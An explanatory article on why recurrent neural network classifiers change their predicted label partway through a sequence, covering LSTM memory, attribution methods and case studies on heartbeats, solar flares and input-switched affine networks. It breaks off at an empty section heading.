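# Why recurrent classifiers change their label partway through an event, and how such switches are explained

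## What a label switch is and what can cause one

A recurrent neural network is a computer model for data that arrive in order, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a heart monitor. It processes the sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier elements. A recurrent classifier is a network of this kind that sorts sequences into classes, and it can give each class a probability at every step. Engineers use such classifiers to recognise abnormal heartbeats, to predict that a driver is about to change lanes and to warn of deterioration in intensive care patients. People or machines often have to act on the label during the event, even though it may change at the next step.

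A label can change correctly because the patient has got worse, or it can change because of the network's internal arithmetic when nothing new has happened to the patient. The two look the same on a screen. Telling them apart requires knowing how the network stores the past and which question an explanation of the change should answer.

### How the network carries the past forward

Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, write the update that all these networks share as

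$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the hidden state, a vector of numbers that passes from each step to the next. $F$ has the same parameters at every step. The hidden state is the network's only memory. If the third input still affects the output at step 50, its influence has passed through 47 updates, any of which could have shrunk or overwritten it.

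The best-known design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and controls the traffic in and out of it with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other numbers. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, give the equations for the input gate $i_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ and the cell state. Let $z_t$ be the input $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ joined into one vector. With the output gate $o_t$ in its usual form, the full set is then

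$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f z_t + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i z_t + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o z_t + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g z_t + b_g)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + g_t \odot i_t\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the weights $W$ and the biases $b$. The fifth line updates the cell state. A forget gate of 1 keeps an entry of the old state whole and a forget gate of 0 erases it, while the input gate sets how much of the new candidate $g_t$ is added. The output gate determines how much of the cell state passes into $h_t$, so information can stay in the cell for many steps without affecting the output. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared eight variants of this design in 5,400 runs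 on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate and the output activation function were its most critical parts.

To produce a label, a last layer turns the hidden state into one score per class, $s_t = Vh_t + b$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_t(k) = \frac{e^{s_t(k)}}{\sum_j e^{s_t(j)}}.$$

The label is the class with the highest probability. Many classifiers compute it only at the last step, but the same output layer can be applied to the hidden state at every step. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*, did this for heartbeats and handwritten digits. In training, they compared the output with the true class only at the final step, so the training objective did not reward correct labels at earlier steps, let alone steady ones.

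### When the label switches

Call the part of the sequence up to step $t$ the prefix. For two classes A and B, the margin is the score of A minus the score of B:

$$m_t = s_t(A) - s_t(B) = \log\frac{p_t(A)}{p_t(B)}.$$

A label switch occurs when the class with the highest score changes between two steps of the same event. When the label switches from class A to class B, the margin between their scores changes sign. With more than two classes, other margins may change sign too, but the label stays the same if only the second- and third-ranked classes swap places.

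The definition depends only on the sign, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether a switch occurred. In a two-class problem, a fall in the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.55 removes most of A's lead but leaves the label unchanged, while a fall from 0.501 to 0.499 switches it. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) give a clinical example, in which a sharp rise in the probability of respiratory failure deserves an explanation even if "normal" remains the top class. The timing of a switch also depends on where the boundary is set. A hospital that raises the alarm at a probability of 0.2 will see switches at different moments from one that waits for 0.5, even if both use the same scores.

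A label switch happens within one event, while the network's parameters stay fixed and only the prefix grows. Two other kinds of change have similar names. If engineers retrain the network, its parameters change, and the same prefix may get a new label. If the data drift, the parameters stay the same but the events come to differ from those in the training set, for example because a hospital has bought new sensors.

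### Six causes

At least six things can push the margin across zero. They overlap, and several may contribute to a single switch, but they call for different responses.

A label may switch because the true class changed during the event. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020) describes data of this kind, in which each patient has a label of 0 or 1 at every time step and the network predicts each one. The network is meant to switch when the patient's condition changes. But a heartbeat or a handwritten digit has one class from beginning to end, so a switch means that at least one of the two labels was wrong. Determining whether the true class changed requires the true labels, because the scores alone do not show it.

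When the true class is fixed, a classifier's label can still change because new evidence corrects an early guess. In *Incremental Sequence Learning* (2016), de Jong converted images of handwritten digits into pen-stroke sequences averaging about 40 steps and fed them to an LSTM. Suppose such a network labels a 3 as a 7 for the first dozen steps and as a 3 after that. This switch is hard to call a fault, because the top of a 3 may look the same as the top of a 7.

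Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, state a condition that separates such corrections from something less innocent. Suppose the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the true frequencies for each prefix. Then

$$p(y \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(y \mid x_{\le t+1})\,\right],$$

where the average runs over the possible next inputs. The probability now equals the average of the probabilities one step later. This does not make every switch a surprise. Let A stand at 0.51, and let the next input lower it to 0.49 with a chance of 90% and lift it to 0.69 with a chance of 10%. The average is still 0.51, although the label will probably switch. What the condition does forbid is a slide that an observer could forecast on average, and a network that merely forgets can produce just that.

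Evidence can also accumulate past the boundary without any one input standing out. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs, switches at 0.5, and receives 0.15 at every step. Its state runs 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, so the label switches at the fourth step, on an input identical to the first three. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) measured how much past events contribute to the score of a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers. When the network flagged fraud, the most recent event contributed only 41% of the score on average. That average is over positive predictions rather than switches, so it doesn't show how often the last event was decisive, but it is evidence against explaining a label by its latest input alone. Some networks accumulate evidence only briefly. In the network-traffic classifier of *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019), the first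 few packets determined the label and later ones hardly mattered.

The reverse of accumulation is fading. Mahto and colleagues consider an LSTM whose input falls to zero after step $t_0$. If one ignores the feedback through $h$, the cell state obeys

$$c_t = f_0^{\,t-t_0}\, c_{t_0}, \qquad T = -\frac{1}{\log f_0},$$

where $f_0 = \sigma(b_f)$ is the value of the forget gate and $T$ is the number of steps in which the memory shrinks by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. With a forget bias of 1, a common starting value, $f_0$ is about 0.73 and $T$ about 3.2 steps. Training can lengthen this a great deal, and different units of one network can have very different timescales; Mahto and colleagues built a layer in which some ran into the thousands of steps.

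The influence of earlier input also fades in newer recurrent designs. *ReplaySSM* (2026) describes the update of Mamba-2, a state-space model, as the old state multiplied by a decay factor between 0 and 1, plus new input. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proved that, in a broad family of such models, an input's influence on a later output shrinks at least exponentially with the distance between them. In its tests on images unrolled into sequences of 1,024 pixels, random noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while noise in the first 32 left it at 65.8%. The effect was smaller for a related model called H3, whose accuracy fell from 65.4% to 56.9% when the noise came at the end.

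Two older experiments suggest the same, though the first is harder to interpret. In *Effects of padding on LSTMs and CNNs*, Dwarampudi and Reddy (2019) brought tweets to equal length by adding zeros. An LSTM classified sentiment as positive or negative with 80.3% accuracy when the zeros came before the tweet, but only 50.1%, which is chance, when they came after it. Its accuracy on the training data was no better with the zeros after the tweet, so the network had never learned the task in that form, and the result doesn't clearly show a trained network forgetting what it had read. Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Why and when should you pool?* They trained LSTMs on ordinary film reviews and added irrelevant Wikipedia sentences only at test time. Accuracy dropped, most of all when sentences were added at both ends. The networks read the text in both directions,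 so adding sentences at both ends separated the review from both final states.

Forgetting can also be active. The tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019) explains that a forget gate can learn to reset the cell when the stored information is no longer needed. An input that closes the gate may cause the switch by erasing the information that supported the old label, even though it adds nothing to memory.

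The remaining two causes have less to do with evidence. Before any informative input arrives, the scores depend almost entirely on the biases, which training tends to set in favor of a common class, so the classifier starts with a default label. The heartbeat classifier of van der Westhuizen and Lasenby started from "normal", by far the largest class in its data, and had to switch labels to classify any other heartbeat correctly. A default can look like an early guess in a plot of scores, but it appears whatever the first inputs are.

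Finally, noise can switch the label when two scores are nearly tied. Sensor noise is the most likely source. Rounding errors in the computer are another possible source, but *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a paper on transformers, which process text without a recurrent state, suggests that their effect is weak. In a model without positional encoding, changing the amount of padding moved the scores by at most 0.0000076, and none of 256 labels changed. Two such errors in opposite directions would shift the margin between two scores by about 0.000015, enough to switch the label only if the scores were almost equal. In versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned as classifiers, where padding altered the computation itself, the label changed in about 40% of 29,463 evaluations, even though the text was identical. It is therefore worth running the same prefix twice before trying to explain a switch.

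### A switch at a step where nothing happens

Fading is the cause that misleads most easily, and a network with a single number for its state is enough to show how. Let

$$h(t) = 0.8\,h(t-1) + x(t), \qquad h(0) = 0,$$

with margin $h(t) - 0.5$, so that the label is A above 0.5 and B below. The inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

| Step | Input | State | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
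| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.14 | A |
| 4 | 0 | 0.512 | 0.012 | A |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4096 | −0.0904 | B |

The label switches at step 5, where the input is zero, as it was at steps 2, 3 and 4. From step 4 to step 5 the margin falls by 0.1024. The update rule accounts for the whole drop, because the state, which holds what remains of the input from step 1, loses a fifth of its value of 0.512 and gains nothing from the zero input.

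An engineer who inspects the data at the moment of the switch will either find nothing unusual or wrongly blame an accidental fluctuation. An input just above 0.0904 at step 5 would have kept the label at A, but so would a slightly larger first input. The evidence missing at step 5 was also missing at step 4, when the label was still A, so its absence alone doesn't explain the switch.

Whether the decline is a mistake depends on how the inputs are generated. If $h$ is read as the probability of A, the condition of Maystre and colleagues requires the average next state to equal $h(t)$. The average next state is $0.8\,h(t)$ plus the average next input, so the condition holds only if the average next input is $0.2\,h(t)$. If a real case of A usually keeps producing signals of about that size, silence is evidence against A and the drift towards B is correct. But if only silence ever follows the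 first signal, the network is losing information it had.

### Why this label, and why the change

Asking why the label is B at step 5 is different from asking why it changed from A to B. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, draws on a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber that distinguishes asking why an object has property P rather than Q from asking why it has P at one time and Q at another. A good answer to either question cites a difference between the two cases compared. For example, a beak and feathers are reasons to classify a picture as a crow, but they do not explain why it is a crow and not a magpie, because a magpie has them too.

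In the small network, the two answers differ. The label at step 5 is B because the state, 0.4096, is below the boundary of 0.5. The label changed because the first input's effect decayed by 0.1024 between steps 4 and 5. The first input appears in both answers with opposite signs, since it still supports A at step 5, but the loss of part of that support is the only reason the label changed to B.

Attribution methods put numbers on such answers. In the definition of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, an attribution gives each input $x_i$ a number $a_i$, its contribution to the output $F(x)$ relative to a baseline $x'$. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of a cause, such as a black image or a row of zeros. An attribution has the property of completeness if the numbers add up exactly to the difference that they explain:

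$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

With zeros as the baseline, attributing the small network's margin at step 5 assigns +0.4096 to the first input and zero to the other four. These attributions correctly sum to the margin's rise from −0.5 at the baseline to −0.0904. The attribution of the label B is therefore complete and correct, yet its only nonzero share belongs to an input that favours A. Subtracting the attributions at step 4 from those at step 5 explains the change, with −0.1024 for the first input and zero elsewhere. This works because the network is linear and the baseline has the same margin at both steps. Kim and colleagues warn that subtraction fails for attribution methods in general, and they treat the change itself as the output to explain, with separate shares for new and old inputs.

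The choice of baseline can reverse the explanation. If inputs of 0.2 are normal and that value is the baseline at every step, the attributions at step 5 become about +0.328, −0.102, −0.128, −0.160 and −0.200. The zero at step 5 now gets the largest negative share because an input of 0.2 was expected there. Neither account is false, but they answer different questions, and readers can't tell which one an attribution answers unless the report states the baseline.

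Even with a fixed baseline, completeness does not determine how much credit each input gets. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, Sundararajan and colleagues show that their own method, integrated gradients, gives all the credit to $x_1$, while an older method from economics splits it equally, although both satisfy completeness. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports the same weakness in a forecasting model, where the total stayed exact but the credit given to each group of inputs changed with the baseline and with the order in which the method revealed the groups.

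Looking only at the slope of the output, its gradient, is no way out. Sundararajan and colleagues take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no importance to the one input that made all the difference. The gates of an LSTM flatten out in the same way near 0 and 1. Integrated gradients avoids the trap by averaging the slope along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

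$$a_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

One can also attribute the classifier's output to its hidden states instead of its inputs. Barberan and colleagues connect the hidden states of all steps to the final layer, so that the weights show how much each step counts for each class. But the hidden state at step 5 also contains whatever information remains from inputs 1 to 4, so a large weight on it does not necessarily mean that anything important arrived at step 5.

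An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes. An explanation can convince a cardiologist even though the network reached its label another way. Because attribution describes the model and not the disease, a faithful explanation can also be medically absurd. The usual test of faithfulness removes the inputs with the highest attributions and measures how much the output changes. But as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out early, the score may drop only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) checked such tests on artificial series in which the informative stretch was known. Simple differences in the height or length of the signal were enough to make attributions look good for one class and poor for the other. The study covered only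 single-variable series and three attribution methods, but these were easy cases, and the tests are unlikely to work better on real recordings.

Label switches are hardest to explain when neighbouring inputs resemble each other, as successive samples of a heartbeat or a steering angle do. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares two models on a series of two correlated values. One model uses only the later value and the other uses both. A marginal influence score gives the earlier value the same importance in both models, so the score can't be used to tell a model that responds to the newest input from one that still depends on an older one.

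## Heartbeats and solar flares: watching the output change step by step

The simplest way to study a label switch is to plot the class probabilities at every step and look for the point where two lines cross. In their study of heartbeats and handwritten digits, van der Westhuizen and Lasenby call this plot the temporal output scores, an idea they took from work on DNA sequences. It shows how the network classifies the first element alone, then the first two, and so on up to the whole sequence. With an LSTM this takes almost no extra computation, since a single pass over the sequence gives the scores for every prefix.

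The study used 89,670 heartbeats from 47 patients, taken from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, a standard collection of electrocardiograms. Each heartbeat was 216 steps long and belonged to one of four classes: normal beats; right bundle branch block, in which the electrical signal reaches the right side of the heart late; paced beats, which a pacemaker triggers; and premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Training and test data came from different patients. An LSTM with one layer of 128 units classified 80.3% of the beats correctly. That figure is hard to judge because normal beats far outnumber the others, so a network that labelled every beat normal would often be right too. The digits came from the MNIST collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. An LSTM with two layers read each image one pixel at a time, row by row, for 784 steps, and classified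 98.7% of the images correctly.

### Labels that change before the evidence, or long after it

The network labelled every digit a nine for the first six steps and then a seven. MNIST images have an empty margin, so the network had read only blank pixels by then, and evidence about the digit cannot have caused the switch. Blank inputs still update the hidden state, and a few such updates were enough to move the scores from one default label to another. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby suggest that the seven reflects the training data, in which sevens are the second most common digit after ones and may be quicker to recognise because of their long flat top. They also consider the order of the examples at the end of training, but neither idea explains why the nine came first.

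The curves diverged later in the image. The network labelled a five correctly and confidently from about halfway through, but labelled a four correctly only at the last moment. The heartbeats started with their default label, "normal", and every example in the study reached its correct label at the very end.

For heartbeats this is odd. The most informative part of a beat is usually the QRS complex, the sharp spike in the trace, and a slower wave follows it before the beat ends. The label did not settle when the spike had passed. The likely reason is that training scored only the output at the final step $T$. For a heartbeat of true class $c$, the loss is

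$$L = -\log p_T(c),$$

and an earlier hidden state affects it only through what it passes on to $h_T$. The network can therefore hold evidence of a paced beat in a form that the output layer does not register until later updates have converted it. All the heartbeats have the same length, so the network could even learn to complete the conversion just in time. The study did not test this. One way to do so would be to freeze the network and train a separate output layer on the hidden states at step 100. If that layer recognised paced beats, the evidence was there long before the label changed.

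Averaging the loss over all steps would give the earlier outputs a target as well:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(c).$$

On average, this loss is lowest when the classifier is calibrated at every step. If the classifier is trained only on its final-step output, beats that it gives a 0.9 probability of being "normal" at step 100 may not be normal 90% of the time.

### Finding the inputs behind the score

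Even a well-calibrated curve shows only when the label changed, not which inputs caused the change, because each output depends on the whole prefix. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby name this as the method's limitation, so they tried three methods that rate each input's importance for $s_c$, the score of the correct class.

The cheapest uses the gradient. Near a given sequence $x^{(0)}$, it treats the network as if it were linear:

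$$s_c(x) \approx s_c(x^{(0)}) + \nabla s_c(x^{(0)})^{\top}(x - x^{(0)}).$$

It rates each input by the size of its gradient, and on both data sets it gave the least readable results.

Occlusion makes larger changes. It replaces a stretch of $w$ inputs with a constant $k$, runs the network, records the score and moves the stretch along by one step. An input's importance is the sum of the scores from all runs in which it stayed visible. Inputs that the score depends on get a high sum, because the runs that hide them score low and are left out of it. The result depends heavily on the width. On the digits, a width of 2 missed important parts of a seven, while a width of 10 marked regions that were much too long.

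A learned deletion mask leaves the choice of what to hide to an optimiser. Fong and Vedaldi had developed the method for images, and van der Westhuizen and Lasenby adapted it to sequences. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each input, where 1 keeps the input and 0 replaces it with $k$:

$$\phi(x; m) = m \odot x + k(1 - m).$$

The network stays fixed while the optimiser looks for the mask that minimises

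$$\lambda_1\lVert 1 - m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lvert m_{t+1} - m_t\rvert + s_c\big(\phi(x; m)\big).$$

The final term favours masks that lower the score of the correct class. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises every deletion, so the mask removes only inputs that matter to the score. The $\lambda_2$ term penalises differences between neighbouring steps, which discourages jagged masks that could lower the score merely by introducing an artificial pattern. The search starts with every input visible and runs for 500 iterations. Changing the two weights altered the size of the marked regions but not which features they covered.

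A cardiologist helped compare these regions with medical practice. For normal beats, the mask marked the peak of the QRS complex and the dip after it. For bundle branch block, it marked a wide dip and an extra bump before the peak, both known signs of the condition. For paced beats, it marked the narrow upstroke of the pacemaker's spike, whereas occlusion marked the fall after the peak. The match was weaker for premature contractions, which cardiologists recognise mainly by the duration of the QRS complex. The study could not establish whether the network used duration. Agreement with medical practice makes an explanation plausible but does not show that it is faithful to how the network classifies beats.

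Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby also used the usual removal test to measure each method's faithfulness, correcting for the number of inputs hidden. The mask lowered the score most, but the optimiser had chosen it to do almost exactly that, so the result is weak evidence that masks are better explanations.

All three methods explain the class score rather than the switch. Replacing $s_c$ in the mask's objective with the change in margin between two steps would make the mask explain the switch, but this was not tested in the study. The study also reports that the pictures became too cluttered to read when the input was several intensive care signals instead of a single trace.

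### A flare score that jumps

Solar flares are sudden releases of magnetic energy on the Sun. Astronomers sort them by peak X-ray brightness into classes A, B, C, M and X, each ten times as bright as the one before. In *Identifying Solar Flare Precursors Using Time Series of SDO/HMI Images*, Chen, Manchester and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM to tell strong flares (M or X) from weak ones (B). Its inputs were 20 numbers that summarise the magnetic field of an active region, a patch of the Sun where the field is intense. They include the total free energy, which is available to power an eruption, and the mean shear angle, which measures how far the field is skewed from its lowest-energy direction. On four regions kept out of training, the network's score rose steeply about 20 to 24 hours before a strong flare. Chen and colleagues could not yet say what this rise meant physically.

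*Interpreting LSTM Prediction on Solar Flare Eruption with Time-series Clustering* (Sun, Manchester and colleagues, 2019) tries to explain the jump. Its LSTM reads one hour of data as five frames, 12 minutes apart, and sliding this window along each region's history gives a curve of scores. Each score depends only on the five frames in its window, so the cause of a jump must be in those frames, not in memory of earlier hours, as it could be in a network that reads the whole history.

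The data covered 402 flares, 97 strong and 305 weak, from 369 regions. Sun and colleagues trained 369 networks, leaving out a different region each time, and drew each region's curve with the network that was not trained on it. This matters because successive samples from one region are very similar, so random splits can leak information from training to test data, as Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advances and Challenges in Solar Flare Prediction*.

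A curve counted as a sudden transition if the score stayed below 0.3 for at least 36 minutes, later stayed above 0.7 for at least 36 minutes, and a strong flare followed. Such a transition preceded 35 of the 97 strong flares. "Sudden" is a loose term, since the rise took one hour in one region and 50 hours in another. The rise ended an average of 48 hours before the flare, with a range of 6 to 158 hours.

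These lead times are less impressive than they look. The training examples all came from between two hours and one hour before a flare, so the network learned to tell strong flares from weak ones when a flare was imminent. Most of the curve lies outside that period, where the scores had no training target, much like the early outputs of the heartbeat network. If one reads the score as the chance of a strong flare in the next hour, a value near 1 two days early is a false alarm. The definition also excludes jumps that came before weak flares, so the 35 cases can't show how reliably a jump predicts a strong one.

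### What changed in the inputs

To find what accompanied the jump, Sun and colleagues compared every hour in a region's history with the hour when its score was lowest. They used dynamic time warping, which measures the distance between two series while allowing for differences in timing. It pairs their values in order, first with first and last with last, and chooses the pairing with the smallest total difference. The distance between two hours with the same rise therefore stays small even if one rise starts 12 minutes later.

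Warping can also hide how fast a quantity grows, so they calculated the same distance for the rates of change. This gave 36 distances for every hour. Many rose and fell together, and principal component analysis condensed them into a few weighted sums. The first sum was large when almost everything had moved away from the baseline. The third, which proved most useful, added the changes in energy, current and magnetic flux and subtracted the fluctuations in shear and field gradients. This third sum was positive for most hours with high scores.

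Region 11190 shows why the subtraction helps. Around 12 April 2011, during several weaker flares, its shear angle rose while its free energy barely changed. The score climbed to about 0.4 and fell back, so the label did not switch. Two days later the free energy rose as well, the score went almost to 1, and a strong flare followed on 15 April.

Sun and colleagues then fitted decision trees, which classify cases by a short series of thresholds, to separate hours scoring above 0.7 from hours scoring below 0.3. A tree using the principal components reached 89.3% accuracy on regions it had not seen. But only 2,419 of the 41,735 test hours had high scores, so always predicting "low" would have been right 94.2% of the time. It is more persuasive that the third component ranked as the most important in all 100 repetitions with different data splits. A tree that used the 36 distances directly split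 first on total free energy. Most high-scoring hours lay more than $2.25 \times 10^{21}$ erg per centimetre from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, dividing this distance by five frames gives the study's reported threshold of $4.5 \times 10^{20}$ erg per centimetre.

The study presents this threshold as a sign that a strong flare is about to happen. However, the trees learned to predict the LSTM's score, so the threshold is informative about flares only as far as the LSTM is right. Some of the jump may also come from how the team prepared the data. They measured the magnetic field only near the polarity inversion line, the border between areas of opposite magnetic polarity. In region 12017, free energy and shear were both exactly zero until 28 March 2014 because the software had found no such line. Once it found one, the inputs and the score rose together within hours.

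### Association, not cause

Sun and colleagues call the changes in free energy and shear "the driving forces behind the sudden transitions", but their evidence shows only an association. They compared hours with high scores to hours with low ones and never altered an input to see whether the score changed. Occlusion and deletion masks have faults, but they alter the input and so test what the heartbeat network responds to. A comparable test for flares would reset the free energy to its level before the jump, keep the other inputs unchanged and run the network again.

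Even that test would be awkward, because the inputs are closely related. Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 among free energy, magnetic flux and two measures of electric current and twist. If only one of them were reset, the inputs would describe a magnetic field unlike any in the training data. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that if they removed free energy from the list, a related quantity could take its place in the tree. Their result therefore supports a claim about a group of related quantities better than one about free energy alone.

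There is independent reason to think the group matters on the Sun, because eruptions need free energy. *Relationship between Successive Flares in the Same Active Region* (2022) used a different statistical method and also placed total free energy among the quantities most closely related to repeated flares. A single threshold is harder to defend, because in region 12381 the LSTM's score was already high while free energy was still well below its level at the time of the flare. *Uncovering Heterogeneity of Solar Flare Mechanism With Mixture Models* (Do, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicted flare intensity better when it allowed several relations between the magnetic quantities and the flares, with each region following one of them. Its test flares came largely from regions that also appeared in the training data, so the gain may be smaller for a new region.

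### Later flare networks

Many later forecasting models used a transformer instead of an LSTM, and explanations of these models differ on which input matters most. In *Prediction of Major Solar Flares Using Interpretable Class-dependent Reward Framework*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same transformer once with an ordinary loss and once with rewards that differed by class and outcome. They explained both versions with SHAP, which averages the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the other inputs. The ordinary version relied most on the magnetic flux near the polarity inversion line and very little on total free energy. The reward-trained version relied most on current helicity, a measure of twist in the field.

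Both versions correctly predicted a strong flare in region 12257, one of Sun and colleagues' 35 cases. But the largest contribution came from flux near the line in one version, raising the probability by 0.14, and from current helicity in the other, raising it by 0.24. Both versions assessed the same region, so the difference must come from the networks. This doesn't refute Sun and colleagues, because credit can be split between related inputs or shift from one to another, but it is a strong reason not to infer a flare mechanism from any one network. *Operational Solar Flare Forecasting System Using an Explainable Large Language Model* (2026) found that the ranking of inputs varied between data splits even for a single design.

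Later work also shows that a high score is not enough for a usable warning. Strong flares made up 24% of Sun's training examples, but only about 3% of the images in a large public data set described by Shao and colleagues have an M or X label. A model trained on the first mix will give scores that are too high for the second. *Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models* (2025) cites a transformer that achieved 0.66 on a measure of skill that ignores how rare flares are, but only 0.16 on one that takes rarity into account.

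Few of these explanations address timing. Wu and colleagues add up each input's contributions over all 40 time steps, which discards the timing information needed to explain a switch. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Deep Learning-Based Solar Storm Predictions* (Rawashdeh, Wang and Herbert, 2025) comes closer by explaining an LSTM's outputs for several sequences from the same active region. Readers must still compare those explanations to infer what caused a change, whereas methods developed for intensive care attribute the change directly.

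## A text network whose switches can be computed exactly

The studies of heartbeats and flares had to infer what moved the score, either by altering inputs or by looking for quantities that changed along with it. An LSTM leaves little choice, because its gates and tanh functions combine the inputs in a way that no simple formula takes apart again. In *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2017), Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues built a recurrent network without these functions. It reads text one character at a time and predicts the next character, so its classes are the 26 letters and the space. Every character $x$ has its own matrix $W_x$ and bias vector $b_x$, and the update is

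$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}.$$

An affine transformation multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. The network has 27 of these transformations, and the input character determines which one it applies. The output layer is the usual one, $s_t = Vh_t + b$.

### One term per earlier character

Putting the update for the first step into the update for the second gives

$$h_2 = W_{x_2}W_{x_1}h_0 + W_{x_2}b_{x_1} + b_{x_2}.$$

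Each further step multiplies the existing terms by one more matrix and adds one more bias. After $t$ steps the scores are

$$s_t = b + \sum_{j=0}^{t}\kappa_j^t, \qquad \kappa_j^t = V\,W_{x_t}W_{x_{t-1}}\cdots W_{x_{j+1}}\,b_{x_j},$$

where $b_{x_0}$ stands for the initial state $h_0$. The vector $\kappa_j^t$ holds what character $j$ contributes to every class score at step $t$. The split is complete, and nobody has to choose a baseline input to compute it.

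The same sum explains a change between two steps. Let $\kappa_j^t(A{-}B)$ be the contribution to the score of A minus the contribution to the score of B. Then

$$m_t - m_{t-1} = \kappa_t^t(A{-}B) + \sum_{j<t}\left[\kappa_j^t(A{-}B) - \kappa_j^{t-1}(A{-}B)\right].$$

The first term is the new character's contribution. The sum measures how much the older contributions have grown, faded or changed sign. For the one-number network that forgot its first input, the formula correctly attributes the whole fall of 0.1024 to the fading of that input's contribution.

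### From "reverse" to "revenue"

Suppose the text so far is "_annual_reve", with underscores for spaces. The next letter could be r, for "reverse", or n, for "revenue". Foerster and colleagues started from a zero state and added up the terms of the seven characters in "_annual" and of the five in "_reve". The margin of n over r is then

$$m = b(n) - b(r) + \kappa_{\_annual}(n{-}r) + \kappa_{\_reve}(n{-}r).$$

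The network predicts n for the full text because the "_annual" term makes the margin positive. Subtracting that term makes the margin negative and changes the prediction to r. This calculation doesn't require running the network again.

Here, subtracting the terms of "_annual" has the same effect as deleting "_annual" from the text. A term depends on its own character and later ones but never on earlier ones, so the five terms of "_reve" are the same ones the network would produce from "_reve" alone. This avoids the unrealistic inputs that weaken other removal tests. The equivalence holds only because "_annual" comes first. If "_the" came before it, deleting "_annual" from the text would also remove seven matrices that had acted on the terms of "_the", so subtraction would no longer match running the network on the remaining text.

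The example compares two histories at the same step, but explaining a label switch requires comparing two steps of one history. In next-letter prediction, the correct answer changes at almost every step, so a switch is unremarkable. A second task in the paper is closer to event classification. A network with 35 hidden units received two kinds of brackets, mixed with a noise character, and had to report at every step how deeply each kind had been nested one step earlier. Its label therefore switches one step after the bracket that caused the change, regardless of which character arrives at that step. Because the network is linear, Foerster and colleagues could rewrite its state in new coordinates that showed the mechanism. One part of the state holds the current counts, and the next update copies them into the part that the output layer uses.

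In the text network, contributions faded at two exponential rates, quickly over the first ten or so characters and more slowly after that. Predictions improved rapidly as the usable history grew to ten characters, but hardly improved beyond that. The characters of "_annual" lie 5 to 11 steps back from the final e, near the edge of this ten-character range.

### An exact split can credit the wrong input

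In a simple example, the network's state is a single number, equal to the margin of A over B. The character p has matrix 1 and bias 1, and q has matrix −1 and bias 0. Starting from zero, the state is 1 after p and −1 after q, so the label switches from A to B. The split at the second step assigns −1 to p and nothing to q, and the formula for the change assigns −2 to p. Both sums are correct. But if the second character had matrix 1 and bias 0, the label would have stayed at A, so most people would say that q caused the switch. Both methods assign q nothing because it only transformed the existing state.

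In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) studied networks that update their state only by multiplying it by a matrix that depends on the input, $h_t = A_x h_{t-1}$. They proved that such a network can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves among a fixed set of states according to its inputs. One of their tasks is parity, in which the network outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so the correct label switches at every 1. The exact split of this network's score has only one term, which attributes the whole score to the initial state.

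How informative the split is therefore depends on how much the biases contribute to the network's computation. Foerster and colleagues found that biases stabilised training and made their network easier to analyse, while Ebrahimi and Memisevic found that added terms harmed learning on tasks like parity. An engineer can also replace the newest character with another and check whether the label still switches, which tests the character's effect through both its bias and its matrix. In the input-switched network, this requires recomputing only one update.

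### How accurate the network was

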